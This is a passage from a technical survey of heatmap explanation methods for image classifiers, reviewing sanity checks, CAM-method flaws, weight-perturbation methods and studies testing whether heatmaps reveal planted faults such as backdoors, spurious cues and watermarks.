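All these problems involve nonlinear networks or products, so it is worth asking whether LRP at least gets a plain weighted sum right. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, argue that it doesn't. They generate two inputs from a signal s, which the model should recover, and a distractor d, which is irrelevant:

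x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best linear model is y = x₁ − x₂, which subtracts the second input to cancel the distractor in the first. If the signal s is 1 and the distractor d is 2, the inputs are 3 and 2, and the output is 1. LRP gives the inputs scores of 3 and −2. According to Kindermans and colleagues, the correct scores are 1 and 0, because only x₁ contains the signal. The extra 2 and −2 come from the distractor, which cancels out in the model's output but not in the heatmap.

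In a photograph, x₁ might be the brightness of a patch that contains the horse and x₂ the brightness of a patch of empty sky, which the network subtracts to correct for lighting. The heatmap would then be strongly negative over the sky, and an observer might well conclude that the network has learned something strange about skies.

Whether this counts as an error depends on what one wants to explain. The output falls when x₂ rises, so scores of 3 and −2 describe the arithmetic fairly and are faithful by the definition used so far. But they don't reliably show which inputs carry information about s, because that depends on how the inputs vary together in the data, which can't be read from the weights alone. Kindermans and colleagues therefore proposed PatternAttribution, a variant that estimates the signal from data. It produced better results in their tests on VGG-16, but Sixt and colleagues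 later found that it too converges towards a fixed picture, though more slowly.

Changing this model's weights gives results that are ambiguous in the same way. Setting the weight on x₂ to zero raises the output from 1 to 3, which proves that the model needs that weight to get the right answer. A researcher could still wrongly conclude from this that x₂ carries evidence about s. Repeating the test with s held fixed and different values of d would correct the mistake. The intact model gives 1 every time, while the altered one gives 1 + d, so the weight must be removing d.

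## Changing the weights to test whether the heatmap follows

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers destroys everything it has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change. Researchers can check this on any classifier without knowing the correct heatmap.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They point out that some popular heatmaps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in an image. An edge detector uses no information about the network, so it can't explain the network's answer, even though a picture of a bird's outline is easy to mistake for an explanation of the label "bird".

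### Resetting the layers

Adebayo and colleagues randomize the weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they give the top layer new random weights and redraw the heatmap for the same image. They then randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until every layer is random. In the independent version, they randomize one layer at a time and leave the others as trained, which shows how much the heatmap depends on each layer.

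Several measures compare each new heatmap with the original. Rank correlation sorts the pixels in both maps by score and measures how well the two orders agree, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. It is calculated once with signed scores and once with absolute values. The structural similarity index compares the maps patch by patch and equals 1 for identical pictures. Another measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

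The largest network tested was Inception v3, which classifies photographs. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as the layers became random. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps didn't change however many layers were random. This method works like the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed too. LRP's positive-only rule also does badly on tests of this kind, as expected if its heatmaps converge to a fixed picture.

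Grad-CAM passed the test less clearly than later papers suggest. On Inception v3, its structural similarity scores were among the highest, alongside those of the two methods that failed. This might be because Grad-CAM maps are so smooth that any two of them get a fairly high similarity score.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained a new network on shuffled labels. It reached over 95% accuracy on the training images by memorising them, but did no better than chance on new ones. The gradient maps changed substantially and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly, but the map for a handwritten digit still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so it looked plausible even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

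### Signs and the shape of the image

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. After several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, the bird was still recognisable in both maps, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

A four-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose that two pixels belong to a black background, with values of 0, and two belong to a digit, with values of 0.9 and 0.8. If the trained network's gradients are 0.3, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, gradient times input gives 0, 0, 0.45 and 0.32. If the randomised network's gradients are −0.6, 0.1, −0.4 and −0.7, it gives 0, 0, −0.36 and −0.56. The digit pixels have changed from evidence for the output to evidence against it, but a heatmap of absolute values shows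 a bright digit on a dark background both times. The background scores are zero for any weights because the input there is zero.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from multiplying by the input. They ran Integrated Gradients on Inception with and without this factor. Without it, the maps looked random once the top three layers had been reset, and their structural similarity to the original was about half what it was with the factor. They repeated the test on a BERT model they trained to judge whether film reviews were positive, and the typical similarity fell to nearly zero even with the factor. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the scores for the whole list are added up to give one score per token, so positive and negative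 values tend to cancel. Text also has no outline to preserve, unlike an image. They used only about ten inputs, but this explanation is consistent with how the scores are calculated.

So Integrated Gradients does respond to the weights. But people often display heatmaps as absolute values, and someone who sees the bird's heatmap that way might not notice that the network was random.

### The choice of task

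Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test can fail a good method because of the images it uses. When the image is a handwritten digit on a black background, a random network will respond mostly to the digit, and the correct heatmap for a trained network also covers the digit. Similar heatmaps therefore don't show that the method ignores the weights. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both the images and what the trained network learns.

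They therefore designed tasks for which a trained network and a random one should get different heatmaps:

- In one task, a network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit had been erased.
- In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the addition, both with 99% accuracy.
- In a third, they placed two small photographs side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy.

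Guided backpropagation passed all of these tasks. In the third, its map covered the espresso but not the baboon when the network was trained, and covered both when the network's weights were random.

This is good evidence that guided backpropagation does more than detect edges. It is also relevant to the horse photograph, which has two candidate objects in different places, like the espresso and the baboon. However, Yona and Greenfeld tested only two methods and relied on example images. On ordinary photographs, a user would still get much the same map from a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between methods.

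### Noise passes, and a reset network keeps some of its behaviour

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from a disagreement between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly in tests that randomise the weights, but they clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in an occlusion test on 1,000 images. The occlusion test replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the network's score fell. Several of these researchers also developed LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their arguments can be checked independently.

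Their first argument is about noise. The structural similarity index contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor is tiny. A program that ignores the network and prints random pixels would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, so some of the gradient's good result may come from its noisiness rather than its dependence on the weights.

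The second argument is that resetting the upper layers doesn't erase everything. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random. A faithful heatmap should therefore be dark over the grass in both cases. Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16's weights up to layer 12, randomised the rest five times and drew LRP heatmaps. Faces, hats and the outline of a fish stood out before and after the randomisation, while a lake and some grass stayed dark.

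Large activations also tend to outweigh small ones, whatever the weights in the layers above. Binder and colleagues prove this for a single unit with random weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. They compare two equal-sized groups of inputs, one with activations at least ten times those of the other. If the total contribution of the group with larger activations is positive, their formula gives a probability of at most about 3% that the other group contributes as much. Regions with strong activations are therefore likely to stay bright after a reset.

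Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. In ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top and plotted all 1,000 logits before and after. They were still clearly correlated, because much of the signal had bypassed the randomised layer. If the output has hardly changed, a faithful heatmap shouldn't change much either.

These are strong reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They are a weaker defence of guided backpropagation in the original experiment, because its maps on Inception v3 hardly changed even when every layer was random and no learned lower layers remained. Binder and colleagues accept that heatmaps should respond to changes in the weights, but they recommend using the test only to check whether heatmaps respond at all. They also admit that their occlusion test is imperfect, since blurred patches produce images unlike those the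 network learned from.

### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix both problems in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. To reduce noise, one version of their test averages each heatmap over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing heatmaps. Gradient methods lost the most from this, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, but the gap between the best and worst methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in structural similarity on VGG-16.

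Their other version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network and measures the relative increase in the heatmap's entropy, a measure of how widely the scores are spread over different values:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

A random network should produce a more disordered heatmap, so a higher score is better. Under this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset. In some combinations, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and the small-constant version of LRP ranked slightly below randomly generated scores.

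All ten methods, including guided backpropagation, responded to the randomisation to some degree, so they all pass the yes-or-no version of the test. But they all did poorly in absolute terms. Hedström and colleagues then checked how reliable the tests themselves are by adding small and large disturbances and seeing whether the results changed when they should. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test and both repairs scored between 0.52 and 0.74. The repairs usually scored slightly higher than the original.

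*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies the test to a new heatmap method for comparing two images, such as a bee and a fly. The weights were shuffled from the top down, from the bottom up and one layer at a time. Eleven of the twelve correlations with the original heatmap lay between −0.18 and 0.30, which the paper interprets as evidence that the heatmap depends strongly on the model. The twelfth, from shuffling a single layer, was 0.92. Either the heatmap method is insensitive to that layer or the layer has little effect on the output, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

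The disagreement has therefore narrowed. None of these critics thinks a heatmap should be independent of the weights, and a method whose heatmap didn't change with them would still be useless for finding out why a network gave an odd answer. But passing the test is weak evidence in a method's favour, and a larger change in the heatmap is little reason to prefer one method to another.

### A region that cannot affect the output

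A researcher can also set some weights to zero, rather than randomising them, so that part of the image provably has no effect on the answer. If the heatmap is bright in that part, it is wrong. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) did this with a modified VGG-16 in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*.

The last convolutional layer of their network produces 256 feature maps, each with 14 rows and 14 columns. Throughout training, they held at zero all the weights that connect the bottom nine rows to the next layer. Each cell in the top five rows still depends on a wide area of the image, so the network loses less than the bottom nine-fourteenths of the photograph. Tracing the connections back to the pixels shows that only the bottom 54 rows of a 224-pixel image, or 24% of its area, cannot influence the output.

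The network still works reasonably well. It labelled 66.5% of test photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights. Most ImageNet photographs have their subject near the centre, so the strip rarely contains anything essential.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 images, each image with two animals of the same kind, one in the usable part and one mostly in the strip. In the first set, STACK-MIX, they joined pieces of two photographs. For the second, STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to produce more natural scenes with one animal on top of another. They measured how much of each heatmap lay in the strip by dividing the root of the summed squares there by the same quantity for the whole map, then multiplying by 100:

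| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |

The strip covers 24% of the area, but an evenly bright heatmap would score 49 because the scores are not percentages of total brightness (the square root of 0.24 is about 0.49). Grad-CAM scores less than half that, so it does favour the right part of the image. But the correct score is zero, and someone who saw the second animal lit up would reasonably conclude that the network had used it.

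Ablation-CAM measures each feature map's importance by intervention. It sets one whole map to zero at a time and measures how much the output drops. This correctly measures how much the map matters, but the method then spreads that importance over every position in the map, including positions the network doesn't use.

Grad-CAM has the same problem because it also applies one coefficient to a whole feature map. Suppose a feature map has only two cells, one at the top of the image and one at the bottom, both with activation 1. The next layer multiplies the top cell by 2 and the bottom cell by 0. The gradients are therefore 2 and 0, and Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by the average, 1, giving each a score of 1. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, so it gives the correct scores of 2 and 0.

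In the horse photograph, a filter for printed text might respond to both the watermark in the corner and a sign in the background. If the later layers use that filter's output only in the corner, Grad-CAM may still highlight the sign.

HiResCAM scores zero but is still inaccurate for part of the photograph. It assigns zero to all nine disconnected rows, which cover the bottom 61% of the photograph when the map is enlarged to the same size. Only 24% of the photograph has no influence on the output. In the band between, the animal can affect the output through the convolutions, but HiResCAM shows nothing. This error comes from assuming that a cell in the last convolutional layer depends only on the pixels directly beneath it. Grad-CAM makes the same assumption.

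Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling layer that keeps the largest activation in each small block, and one final layer. The weights from the lower half of the pooled maps are zero, and the others are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If there are V filters and V is greater than 20, the average Grad-CAM score at any position is at least

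((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/16π) · (τ²/hw) · ‖m‖

Here h and w are the height and width of the feature maps, h′ and w′ are those dimensions after pooling, and ‖m‖ measures the brightness of the image patch under the filter at that position. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, including in the half of the image that the network can't use.

With random weights, the weighted sum of feature maps at a given position is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the average over many random networks has to be above zero. The theorem proves that the zeroed weights don't prevent a positive average, but only the experiment with the trained network is evidence that the problem remains after training.

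Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, and the two results don't conflict. Resetting the weights changes the coefficients, so the map changes, but the test can't detect whether each coefficient is applied in the right place.

### Different heatmaps for nearly the same answers

Unlike Taimeskhanov and colleagues, other researchers have deliberately designed networks to mislead Grad-CAM. In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) altered a VGG-16 so that Grad-CAM produced heatmaps of their choosing. The network's accuracy stayed at 71.59% and its scores barely changed. Some versions required changes to the network's structure as well as its weights. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) also trained a network to make its Grad-CAM heatmaps unreliable.

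Viering and colleagues say that Grad-CAM is "not 'broken'" and remains useful for normally trained networks. Training is unlikely to produce a network like their manipulated ones by accident. But the result matters to anyone investigating a classifier that someone else supplied, because neither good accuracy nor sensible heatmaps would rule out tampering.

### Building heatmaps from weight changes

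Researchers have also used weight changes to make the heatmap itself. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, in *NoiseGrad*, start from an existing method, such as the gradient, and average its heatmaps over many slightly altered copies of the network:

E_NG(x) = (1/M) Σᵢ E(x, Wᵢ), where Wᵢ = W · ηᵢ

E(x, Wᵢ) is the heatmap for image x in the i-th copy, M is the number of copies, and ηᵢ multiplies each weight by its own random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1. Ten copies were enough in the experiments.

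They choose the amount of noise so that the network loses about 5% of its advantage over guessing. For a ten-label classifier with 90% accuracy, guessing gives 10%, so the noise should reduce accuracy by 5% of the 80-point difference, to 86%. They hypothesize that the noise moves the boundary between labels closer to the image in some copies, which gives stronger gradients for the features that decide the label.

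The main test used a ResNet-9, a small network by current standards, trained on handwritten digits placed on random photographic backgrounds so that only the digit could determine the label. Over 256 images, the share of top-scoring pixels that fell on the digit rose from 0.73 with the plain gradient to 0.83 with NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the weights. SmoothGrad, which adds noise to the image instead, also reached 0.83. NoiseGrad made the heatmap less sensitive to small changes in the image, reducing the sensitivity measure from 0.076 to 0.022. The correlation between pixels' scores and the effect of altering those pixels rose only from 0.34 to 0.36, with a spread of about 0.15 between images. The heatmaps were also less concentrated on a few pixels than those from the plain gradient. In a further test of localisation on networks up to ResNet-50, NoiseGrad beat the plain gradient every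 time.

So NoiseGrad mostly makes heatmaps steadier and better aligned with the object. The small gain in correlation suggests they are only slightly more faithful.

Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou (2026), in *From Weight Perturbation to Feature Attribution for Explaining Fully Connected Neural Networks*, change specific weights instead of adding noise to all of them. Their method, XWP, takes all the weights that lead out of one pixel and returns them to the values they had before training. The pixel's score is the resulting drop in the output for the chosen label:

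Rᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with pixel i's weights reset)

A second version, XWPᶜ, resets the weights of every other pixel and leaves only pixel i's as trained.

They tested both on small images of printed digits and of clothing, using a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 400 and 100 units, and ten outputs. The first measure was the average drop in confidence after deleting the top 20% of pixels, where higher is better. The second was the area under the confidence curve as pixels are deleted in order of importance, where lower is better. SHAP did best on both measures for digits (0.357 and 0.095), and Integrated Gradients did best on both for clothing (0.661 and 0.461). On digits, XWP (0.308 and 0.138) did worse than simply blanking out each pixel (0.327 and 0.126), though only slightly on the second measure. On clothing, XWP (0.647 and 0.473) beat blanking (0.636 and 0.489) on both measures.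 Both versions beat LRP on both measures in both datasets.

Blanking pixels is known to create images unlike the training data. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou argue that changing weights avoids this problem, but the advantage appears small. Pixel i adds xᵢwᵢⱼ to the total of hidden unit j. Blanking the pixel to zero changes this total by −xᵢwᵢⱼ, while resetting its weights to their original values wᵢⱼ⁰ changes it by xᵢ(wᵢⱼ⁰ − wᵢⱼ). The two changes differ only by xᵢwᵢⱼ⁰, which is small if the untrained weights were small. In that case, the later layers receive nearly the same unusual signal either way. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou do notice that many XWP heatmaps closely resemble those from blanking.

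The formula also partly explains why XWP's heatmaps look clean. A black pixel has xᵢ = 0, so resetting its weights changes nothing and its score is exactly zero. If a missing stroke distinguishes a 3 from an 8, XWP can't show this on a black background.

The method needs a copy of the network from before training, and people who download a trained classifier may not have one. It also doesn't carry over directly to convolutional networks, where no weight belongs to a single pixel. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou leave convolutional networks and transformers to future work.

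NoiseGrad and XWP both change weights, but each produces one score per pixel. NoiseGrad alters all the weights at once and averages the results, so the heatmap doesn't show which weights mattered. In the XWP experiments, each pixel has 400 outgoing weights, one to each unit in the first hidden layer, and XWP combines their effects into a single score for that pixel. Resetting the same weights grouped by the unit they lead into would instead give 400 scores, one for each hidden unit.

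## Looking for planted faults with heatmaps

People have used heatmaps to find real faults in image classifiers, and the horse watermark is the best-known example. These successes don't show how often heatmaps miss a fault, because nobody can count the faults that went unnoticed. To measure that, researchers train networks to have known faults and check whether the heatmaps reveal them.

### Watermarks and image borders

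Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model built on hand-designed image features, on a standard set of 9,963 photographs with 20 labels. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model, but only the older model relied on the watermark. The LRP heatmaps showed this difference, which the test results did not. The network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the older model's lay mostly on the watermark, a source tag in the lower left corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs.

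They confirmed this by editing photographs. When they removed the tag, the older model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a sports car in a meadow, the older model classified the picture as a horse.

Looking through thousands of heatmaps by eye is slow, so they also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups:

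1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image with a given label.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each heatmap to the few that resemble it most, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Show the groups to a person, who decides whether any of them looks suspicious.

The third step uses a matrix W, with a 1 wherever two heatmaps are linked, and a diagonal matrix D containing each heatmap's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of D − W equals the number of completely separate groups. If four heatmaps form two linked pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups usually overlap a little, so we look for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump to larger values.

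For the older model's horse images, SpRAy found four groups. One contained horses with riders, one contained hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, and two contained the tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs.

SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network. Some heatmaps for "aeroplane" were bright along the top and bottom edges of the image. The network needed square images, so a preparation step filled the missing strips by copying the edge pixels, which for aeroplanes usually produced plain blue strips. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 labels by eye without noticing the problem.

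They tested the suspicion by filling the strips with different colours and with noise. Random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score the most, a random plain colour lowered it less, and sky blue lowered it the least. On photographs without aeroplanes, sky-blue strips raised the score.

These tests are more convincing than the heatmaps alone. The heatmaps came from the α = 2, β = 1 version of LRP, which Sixt and colleagues later found to give much the same picture whichever label is being explained, so a bright border may have had nothing to do with "aeroplane" in particular. The tests measured the aeroplane score directly. They also showed that the network responded to smooth, sky-coloured strips, whereas the heatmaps showed only a location. It remained unknown which filters detect the strips and how later layers combine them with evidence from the aeroplane itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues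 acknowledge that an ideal explanation would extract the whole causal chain from input to output, and that no such explanation was available.

Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, criticize heatmaps for conveying little beyond a rough silhouette. They trained a network to resist small malicious changes to images, then altered photographs until its answer changed. In one case the network had misclassified a Cairn terrier as a lighter, an error they attribute to the patterned clothing behind the dog. The alterations often fell outside the region that Grad-CAM highlighted, so someone who looked only at that region would have missed some of the ways to change the output. Grad-CAM may still have correctly located the evidence for the original answer, since the best place to change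 an answer may be elsewhere.

### Twenty-four faulty networks

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, ran a broader test. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, and collected 24 anomalous ones with seven types of fault. Ten of the anomalous networks had what they call stark faults, which usually lower accuracy on ordinary photographs:

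- Three learned from images with added random noise.
- Six learned from images altered to fool them.
- One learned from images with altered textures, which made it rely more on shape.

The other 14 had subtle faults, most of which barely affect ordinary accuracy:

- Six had a backdoor, so they gave wrong answers whenever a trigger pattern was present.
- Four had a spurious cue. During training, the number of the correct label appeared in the bottom right corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the images.
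- Three never saw any images of one class, such as backpacks.
- One learned from photographs with blurred faces.

For each image, they compared an anomalous network's heatmap z with the heatmaps z₁ to z₁₂ from the normal networks:

anomaly score = (average distance from z to each zᵢ) / (average distance between two of the zᵢ)

If the average distance is 0.6 between the anomalous heatmap and the normal ones, and 0.4 among the normal ones, the score is 1.5. The distance is computed from a separate network's features and agrees well with human judgements of similarity.

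For the first task, detection, the researchers averaged the score over 50 ordinary test photographs and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of every normal network. Grad-CAM detected nine of the ten networks with stark faults but only four of the 14 with subtle ones. Heatmaps are least necessary for stark faults, because a drop in accuracy usually reveals them anyway.

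The second task, localisation, was to pick out the inputs on which a network behaves abnormally. For each network with a subtle fault, they took 40 normal images and 40 that should bring out the fault, for example by containing the backdoor trigger. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%, and with this many images, a result between 40% and 60% is indistinguishable from guessing.

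| Fault | Networks | Detected by Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM AUROC (%) | Detected by Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 6 | 3 | 95–99 | 1 | 94–99 |
| Spurious cue | 4 | 1 | 53–55 | 4 | 42–85 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 58–81 | 0 | 46–61 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 76 | 0 | 85 |

Grad-CAM was nearly perfect at picking out images with a backdoor trigger, yet it detected only half of the backdoored networks. The detection task used ordinary photographs without the trigger, so no heatmap could highlight it. In the localisation task, the researchers supplied the trigger.

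The high AUROC for backdoors may also overstate what the heatmaps contribute. Each heatmap explained the label its own network gave. On an image with a trigger, a backdoored network usually gives a wrong label, so its heatmap and the normal networks' heatmaps often explain different labels. Some of the difference between the heatmaps could come from that alone, and anyone could see the wrong label without a heatmap.

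Grad-CAM did no better than guessing on the printed numbers, although they always appeared in the same corner. Denain and Steinhardt had expected heatmaps to do well on any fault with a definite location, and they can't explain the result. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may be partly responsible, because Integrated Gradients, which scores individual pixels, did much better on three of the four networks. Strangely, Integrated Gradients did worst on the network that had seen a number in every training image.

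Denain and Steinhardt designed these tests to be easy, so a failure counts for more than a success. Real networks differ in much more than their random starting point, which makes an abnormal heatmap harder to recognise. Half of the backdoors came from tampering with 30% to 50% of the training data, far more than an attacker would probably risk. An investigator would also have to think of the abnormal inputs, and would rarely have 12 normal copies of the network for comparison. Denain and Steinhardt mention an earlier study where the backdoors were more sophisticated and most heatmap methods failed to locate the trigger. In a later study, most methods located the trigger approximately but did not beat a simple baseline.

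### Backgrounds, wrong labels and unfamiliar images

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested 15 heatmap methods, including two versions of LRP but not Grad-CAM. In one experiment, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. It could distinguish empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

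They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that was bright over the whole background and dark over the animal. The two versions of LRP had structural similarities of 0.65 and 0.69, among the best results, while two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1. On a second measure, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. That measure adjusts the ideal heatmap using the method's own heatmap for the empty background, so a high score partly reflects consistency between the method's own heatmaps. Even so, most of the methods showed that the network was using the background.

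The heatmaps did much worse at revealing wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels on 10% of the training images, then compared heatmaps for the same image from a network trained with the wrong label and one trained with the right label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. The fault is in the label, so no part of the picture corresponds to it.

Unfamiliar images caused a different problem. The researchers gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. The small-constant version of LRP produced heatmaps with a similarity of 0.77 to those from a network trained on clothing, although the rank correlation between the pixel scores was only 0.01. A person would see the outline of a shirt in both heatmaps and might assume that the digit network recognises shirts. The researchers also ran a randomisation test, with results much like the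 earlier ones.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw photographs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps from one of three gradient methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants said the heatmap didn't highlight the part of the image they had expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway. Participants rejected the classifiers with other faults more firmly, mostly because the breed names were wrong rather than because of the heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might use heatmaps more when they can't judge the labels themselves.

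### Hospital tags that nobody mentioned

The participants in that study had no particular fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested directly how much this matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted three spurious cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To check that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images with other labels and measured how often the network's answer changed to the label associated with the cue. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and label.

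The heatmaps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the faulty network's heatmaps were moderately similar to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. The similarity scores were 0.65 to 0.67 for the first three methods and 0.81 for guided backpropagation. So a heatmap can give some support to a person who already suspects the tag. None of the methods worked reliably for the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

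The normal networks produced false alarms. On the hand X-rays, the gradient's similarity to the same ideal heatmap was 0.56 for a network that didn't use the tag, compared with 0.65 for the faulty one. On the dog photographs, the normal network's heatmap looked slightly more suspicious than the faulty one's, with a similarity of 0.76 compared with 0.71. A tag may be bright in a gradient heatmap just because it has sharp edges and high contrast.

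Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from the faulty and normal networks on images without the tag, and concluded that an unsuspecting user would notice nothing. The evidence for this is less clear than they suggest, because the heatmaps did differ for three of the methods. Their similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which mostly counts as weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. But a user would need a normal network to see the difference, and would then have to guess that a tag was involved from images that don't contain one.

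*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes the more optimistic view that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious cues. It proposes a score that can be compared across all types of explanation. The lack of such a score is a fair criticism of Adebayo and colleagues, who measured heatmaps by visual similarity and other explanations by a statistical test, so the types are hard to rank against each other.

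Their user study is easier to interpret. They randomly assigned 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, either to a group that was told about possible spurious cues or to one that wasn't. The participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5, with one of three kinds of explanation or none. One was the SmoothGrad heatmap. Another was TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies, such as the tag. The third listed the training images with the most influence on the prediction. The median ratings were:

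| Explanation | Normal, not told | Faulty, not told | Normal, told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The heatmaps made people a little more cautious about the faulty classifier, with a median of 3 instead of 4, but not enough to reject it. Warning them about possible cues didn't change the median. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected it. With TCAV, users can test a suspicion directly because they name the concept, whereas with a heatmap they have to decide for themselves whether a bright patch is serious.

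### Similar accuracy, different heatmaps

Planted faults let researchers compare a heatmap with a known answer. Without a known answer, people may take a heatmap more seriously if it stays the same after retraining or if other networks produce a similar one. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) examined both kinds of agreement in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*. They trained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images, using 1,367 images rated by 25 people.

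They took six existing image networks, kept their weights fixed and trained a small network on top of each to predict the ratings. They repeated this ten times per network with different random starting points and data splits. The correlations between predicted and actual ratings averaged 0.50 to 0.63. Even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because people disagree with each other.

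Grad-CAM heatmaps from the same network were very stable. The average correlation between repeated runs was 0.99 for four of the six networks, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. Correlations between different networks were much lower, mostly weak to moderate. With a method that masks small patches of the image, correlations between networks were close to zero, except for 0.35 between VGG-16 and VGG-19.

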